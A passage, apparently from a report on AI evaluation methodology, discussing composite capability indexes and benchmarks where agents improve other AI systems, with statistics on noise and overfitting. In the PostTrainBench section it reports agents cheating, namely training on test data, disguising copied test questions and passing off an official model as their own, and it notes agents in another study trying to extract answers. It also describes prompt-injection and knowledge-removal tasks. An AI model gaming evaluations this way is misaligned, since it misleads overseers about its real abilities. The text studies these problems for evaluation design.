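so a model that scored 30 on the old version would get about 16 on the new one. Subtracting the average difference of 10 points would have given 20. Real scores won't fall exactly on a line, so the evaluator should test the conversion on another shared model. If the prediction misses by 3 points, a 3-point difference between models scored on different versions means very little.

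Linking needn't be expensive, because the shared models only have to attempt the components that changed. For the new Terminal-Bench, each model would make 198 attempts, three at each of 66 tasks. The shared models should cover a wide range of scores and come from several developers, since models from different developers have different strengths. Some should have weights that anyone can download, because a company can withdraw a model it hosts.

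A latent-ability model links versions of an index as part of the calculation, provided that enough AI models have attempted both the old and new benchmarks. In a discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch said its rough plan was to keep the same two anchor models as it adds benchmarks. Other models' values can still shift when new results arrive, so all the values in a trend plot should come from one edition.

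Comparisons go out of date quickly. By November 2026 the Artificial Analysis index had reached version 5.0, which weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at 25% each, according to Raschka's gallery of language models. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 points on an earlier version.

### Which method suits which claim

| Method | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
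| Separate component scores | An agent has a particular ability | Small components vary a lot by chance |
| Average over benchmarks | A does better than B across these fields, at these weights | A large change in one field can disappear |
| Average over tasks | A solves more of this pool of tasks than B | The largest benchmark dominates |
| Borda count | A ranks higher than B among these agents | Adding another agent can reverse the order |
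| Pairwise majority | A beats B on most components | The size of each win is lost, and there may be no overall order |
| Latent ability | Models are improving faster than before, although the tests have changed | A specialised ability can look like noise |
| Time horizon | Agents can do longer tasks of this kind than before | There are few long tasks, and most of their human times are estimates |

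An evaluator can calculate several of these from the same results with almost no extra work, and should be more confident in a conclusion that holds under all the methods suited to it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, used the ECI for its main analysis and then repeated it with the Artificial Analysis index. The results for its first two hypotheses had the same direction with both indexes, although the second covered the models in only 55% of the 18,574 papers.

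## Scoring an agent by how much it improves another system

The evaluations so far score an agent on tasks it attempts itself. An evaluator worried about automated AI research may also want to know whether an agent can improve other AI systems.

Brown, Labib and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Enhance*, proposed a benchmark for this. A top-level agent, which is the one under evaluation, modifies a reference agent. The top-level agent's score is the reference agent's gain on a component benchmark:

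improvement = score after the changes − score before

If the reference agent solves 20 of 100 tasks at first and 29 afterwards, the top-level agent scores 9 points. The reference agent can be a copy of the top-level agent, which makes this close to a test of self-improvement.

METR already had tasks in which one agent had to run another, work out why it failed and fix it. But the agent being fixed had only trivial work to do, such as counting the files in a folder that were about machine learning, and the scores could take only a few values. Brown and colleagues wanted tasks in more fields, with continuous scores, on which success would be a reason for concern, much as Open Philanthropy had asked for the year before. They thought they might lack the expertise to write such tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so they used existing benchmarks. A change that helps with only one task also raises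 the score less when a benchmark has many tasks.

The focus is on harnesses because a better harness takes little computing power to develop and is easy to copy. If someone discovered a much better one, people could immediately apply it to models that are already public, and regulators would find that hard to prevent. A breakthrough that requires training a new model would probably spread more slowly.

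### What the four components measure

The plan used four benchmarks. Impact Academy's code repository, *Auto-Enhance*, describes the tasks the team built, some of which are narrower than planned.

| Component | Task for the top-level agent | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Remove cybersecurity knowledge from Llama 3 8B with a set method | It can apply a published technique to a model's weights |
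| CyberSecEval 2 | Make another agent resist prompt injection | It can strengthen an agent's defences |
| MLAgentBench | Improve the harness of a research agent | It can make an AI researcher more effective |
| SWE-bench | Choose the model that works best in a given harness | It can run a sound comparison |

For WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, success means a lower score. The assigned method, RMU, trains the model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing while ordinary text doesn't. The evaluator also has to check general tests such as MMLU, because a model that the agent has broken would also score low on WMDP, getting about 25% by guessing.

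CyberSecEval 2 covers several security risks, and Auto-Enhance uses the part on prompt injection, in which a message is designed to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The model holds a secret, and 251 tests use 15 kinds of trick to extract it. The score is the percentage of these attempts that fail. A model that refuses every request would score 100%, so this task also needs a check on usefulness.

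Both tasks are protective, so an agent that does well on them has shown engineering skill that it might also use for harm, but not the harmful ability itself. Brown and colleagues suggested a variant in which the agent restores WMDP knowledge, which would give more direct evidence but also produce a more dangerous model. They also thought that success on the prompt injection task would show that an agent could help others withhold information from people. This inference seems weak, since the agent's owner wants it to keep secrets from attackers.

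MLAgentBench is the most relevant to automated AI research. It has 13 machine-learning tasks, such as improving an image classifier by at least 10%. Normally the agent under evaluation improves the classifier itself, but in Auto-Enhance it improves the research agent that does this work. It should change the research agent's prompts or tools rather than give it a tip such as "add more layers", which would help with only one task.

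For SWE-bench, the plan was to improve a bug-fixing agent's design, but the repository's task is to pick the best model for an existing agent. This is useful, though the possible gain depends almost entirely on which models are listed as options.

### Results from 2024

In a pilot, GPT-4o rewrote the prompt for mt0-large, a small language model that classified research abstracts as about AI safety or not. GPT-4o's two prompts reached 40% and 44% accuracy, while two human-written prompts reached 0% and 24%. The researchers called the human prompts naive. They also told GPT-4o which function to change and which script to run.

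Random guessing would score 50% on questions with two possible answers, so all four prompts did worse than chance. The small model probably often failed to answer in the required format, and much of GPT-4o's gain may have come from fixing that.

In a workshop paper later that year, Brown and colleagues reported that agents could make other systems more resistant to prompt injection, fix non-trivial bugs in harnesses, compare models within a harness and make progress on removing knowledge. They called the work "first steps" towards a broad benchmark. These tasks require quite different skills. Fixing a bug, for example, restores performance that the reference agent should already have had, which is easier than improving a sound agent.

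### PostTrainBench: training a small model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on training models. Each agent started with a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The agent had ten hours, one H100 (a powerful chip for AI work) and internet access to make the model as good as possible at one benchmark. It got no starter code or training data. Pairing each of four small base models with each of seven benchmarks gave 28 combinations.

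The overall score is a weighted average, with each benchmark's weight proportional to

1 / (official models' score − base models' score)

The official models are the versions that their developers trained to follow instructions. The gap is 27.5 points on AIME and 83.5 on BFCL, so AIME gets about three times the weight of BFCL. Closing half the gap on any benchmark therefore adds the same amount to the overall score.

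The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the paper.

| Benchmark | Weight | Base models | After Opus 4.6's training | Official models | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 23% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 22% | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| HealthBench, easy part (health advice) | 18% | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
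| HumanEval (short programs) | 11% | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 9% | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 9% | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 7% | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| Overall | | 7.5% | 23.2% | 51.1% | 36% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9% overall, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. The rise to Opus 4.6's 23.2% is fast, but much of it may come from basic skills. BFCL alone accounts for about a third of Opus 4.6's gain. On GPQA, closing 61% of the gap only brought the models to 25.5%, which is about chance. The base models had scored below chance because they often didn't answer in the required format.

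For this reason, Rank and colleagues expect that reaching about 30% overall will be relatively easy. They also showed the base models a few worked examples and dropped the chat format. The models then scored 18.1% without any training, which is more than Opus 4.5 achieved with training. A gain over 18.1% is therefore better evidence of research skill than a gain over 7.5%, and by that standard Opus 4.6 gained only 5.1 points.

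Agents sometimes train a model to score higher than its developer's official version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent was training only for BFCL, while Google needed a model that was good at many things.

A judge model checked runs for cheating, and any run it flagged got the base model's score. The judge raised 23 flags for training on test data, across five agents. One agent copied test questions and renamed functions to disguise them, and another submitted an official model as its own work. Opus 4.6 had the most flags, 12 across 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and had no flags. Replacing the score of a flagged run makes sense for a leaderboard, but an evaluator who wants to estimate an agent's ability should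 repeat the run, because the replacement score doesn't show what the agent could have done without cheating.

Later scores are higher, though less certain. Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench*, which lists results up to the end of May 2026, gives 28.5% for a version of Opus 4.6 with a longer context and 31.9% for GLM-4.7 with a new method called ANDES. In the original paper, GLM-4.7 only matched the untrained models. Wizwand's list puts the official models at 44.8%, not 51.1%, so it may calculate the average differently. According to LLM Stats, MiniMax reported 37.1% for its M3 model, but nobody has verified that score.

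### Evo-Bench: improving a harness

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can improve a harness while the model inside it stays the same. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, began with a harness that could only run commands and submit an answer. The agents could test their changes on 160 tasks, for up to 20 rounds and 48 hours. The researchers then ran each finished harness on 448 other tasks from the same five benchmarks.

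| Harness | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Improved by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Improved by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol got within 1.2 points of the human result, which combines three existing harnesses, one for each kind of work. The overall score averages five benchmarks, and the two that test search account for 13.1 points of its 16.6-point gain. The starting harness had no web search tool, so GPT-5.6 Sol added one, along with a program that removes clutter from web pages. This took real engineering, but a search tool was also the most obvious thing to add.

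GPT-5.6 Sol beat the human harness on general tasks, though there were only 64 of them. Its lead of 3.1 points is two tasks.

Huang and colleagues' choice of tasks probably made the gains larger. They ran 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 harnesses and favoured those on which the better harnesses did better. This helps the test separate agents, but the same harnesses would probably help less on a random sample of tasks. The 12 harnesses came from runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first three took the top three places among the nine models in the final results. They may be the best models, but the selection could have favoured tasks that suit the kind of harness they build.

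Other work also finds that gains depend on what limited the reference agent. *Agents Can Now Improve Other Agents* (Siegel, 2026) describes 105 runs with VeRO, a framework from the company Scale. Agents improved other agents where success depended on using tools and organising the work, but not where it depended on the underlying model's reasoning. The abstract of the Meta-Agent Challenge, which OpenTrain reproduces, reports however that agents as designers rarely matched human-engineered systems, and that results varied a lot between runs. *AIE-Bench*, another 2026 benchmark, uses almost the same two roles as Auto-Enhance, on terminal or tool-calling tasks.

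### Noise in the difference between two scores

An improvement score is the difference between two measured scores, so it includes the error in both. Suppose a component has 100 tasks and the reference agent solves about half of them. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. If the two scores are independent, their difference has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. A top-level agent that made no useful changes would appear to improve the reference agent's score by 7 points or more about one time in six. A real improvement of 10 points would be statistically significant only about 30% of the time.

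If the reference agent attempts the same tasks both times, comparing the results task by task can reduce the standard error. Suppose the agent passes 15 tasks that it failed before and fails 5 that it passed before. The gain is still 10 points, but the standard error falls to about 4.4 points.

The top-level agent also does different work each time, and running the reference agent more often doesn't reduce that variation. Opus 4.5's three runs of PostTrainBench had a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so a single run could easily have given it 13% or 21%. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the half-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 is very weak evidence of which is better. Repeating the work can be expensive. One run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than $500, though GLM-5.2 scored 43.5 for under $40.

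If all the top-level agents start with the same reference agent, an error in its starting score affects their measured improvements equally. Their ranking stays the same, but a starting score that is too low by chance can make them all look as if they helped.

### Unequal room to improve

It isn't obvious whether raising a reference agent's score from 20% to 40% is harder than raising it from 80% to 90%. The first is a gain of 20 points but removes only a quarter of the remaining failures, while the second is a gain of 10 points and removes half of them.

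In Evo-Bench, GLM-5.2 improved harnesses for three models. A small Qwen model's score rose 15.3 points from 13.9, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose 13.8 points from 29.7, and that of a copy of GLM-5.2 rose 10.4 points from 38.0. An evaluator who compared two top-level agents using different reference agents could mistake a difference like this for a difference in the top-level agents' skill.

Dividing each gain by the room for improvement, as PostTrainBench does in effect, makes such results easier to compare, but it also magnifies noise when that room is small. For the agent that went from 80% to 90% on 100 tasks, the gain has a standard error of 5 points. When the gain is expressed as a share of the 20 points available, the standard error becomes 25 percentage points.

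It is simpler to give every top-level agent the same reference agents and report the reference agents' scores before and after its changes. At least one reference agent should already have a good harness, because otherwise the test mostly measures whether the top-level agent can add obvious missing parts.

### Overfitting and access to the test

A top-level agent usually tries many versions and keeps the best. Suppose it makes 20 versions of a reference agent, none better than the original, and tests each on 100 tasks. If every version has an independent 50% chance of solving each task, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 59%. The evaluator therefore needs fresh tasks for the final score.

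PostTrainBench's instructions let agents measure their models on the target benchmark during the run, so some of the final gain may come from picking a version that scored well by chance. Evo-Bench kept its 448 final tasks separate from the ones agents could see. GLM-5.2 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the visible tasks, by a measure that also rewards early progress, but scored 2.8 points lower on the final ones.

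Fresh tasks don't prevent every kind of overfitting. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini on four benchmarks about what people believe and want. The builders were given labelled examples equal to 5% of the data. The best harness raised average accuracy from 49% to 91%, largely by moving work into ordinary code, handling each benchmark separately and enforcing the answer format. On one benchmark, BigToM, the builders found that fixed rules could produce the answers. A harness that uses such rules can do very well on new BigToM questions without making GPT-5.4-mini better at understanding people.

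Agents may also search for the answers, as they did in PostTrainBench. The abstract of the Meta-Agent Challenge reports that agents under strong pressure to score well tried to extract the correct answers. Evaluators should keep the final tasks and the verifier on a separate machine, take the finished system from the top-level agent, and run the test themselves. If the components are public, evaluators should also restrict web access or use private tasks.

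### Whether gains carry over to other benchmarks

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that other teams had trained to do well on SWE-bench. These models scored 13 to 33 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the models they started from. The researchers then gave them four other coding tests. Three involved writing, completing or repairing code in Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, and the fourth was LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles.

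Scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons, and no model improved on all four tests. OpenHands LM 32B, for example, gained 30.2 points on SWE-bench Verified but dropped from 47.4% to 13.9% on repairing Django code, partly because it sometimes failed to follow instructions. Shibaev and colleagues also trained two models on one Django task at a time. Each model always improved on the task it was trained on, but scores fell in 13 of 18 comparisons on other tests.

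This is good evidence that a large gain on one benchmark needn't carry over, even to work on the same code, but weaker evidence that nothing carries over. Six of the seven SWE-bench models did slightly better at writing Django code, by 0.3 to 4.7 points. Each model attempted each task only once, so noise could have raised or lowered the scores by a few points. The models were also fairly small, and their SWE-bench training had prepared them to work in an agent harness, but the Django tests ran without one. Improvements to a harness might carry over better than training does, or worse if they contain rules for a particular benchmark.

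The best remedy is to hold out whole benchmarks. The top-level agent modifies the reference agent using one benchmark, and the evaluator tests the reference agent before and after on others that the top-level agent hasn't seen. Suppose the top-level agent works with SWE-bench, and the reference agent gains 12 points there, gains 6 on a different coding benchmark and loses 10 on customer service. The reference agent has become better at coding but worse at customer service, and the SWE-bench score alone wouldn't have shown the decline.

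Anthropic uses a similar design in its testbeds for automated researchers. In one, the training data come from two collections of human preferences about chatbot answers. The first final test uses held-out examples from those collections, and the second uses two other benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. In the coding testbed, the second test uses harder problems from the same collection.

The threat determines which components to hold out. If the worry is that agents will speed up AI research in general, the evaluator should hold out research tasks of a different kind and check whether the gains carry over to them. But someone who wants an agent for breaking into networks doesn't need it to be good at anything else, so for that threat the evaluator should hold out networks that the top-level agent hasn't seen. A large gain on those networks would be worrying even if the reference agent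 became worse at everything else.
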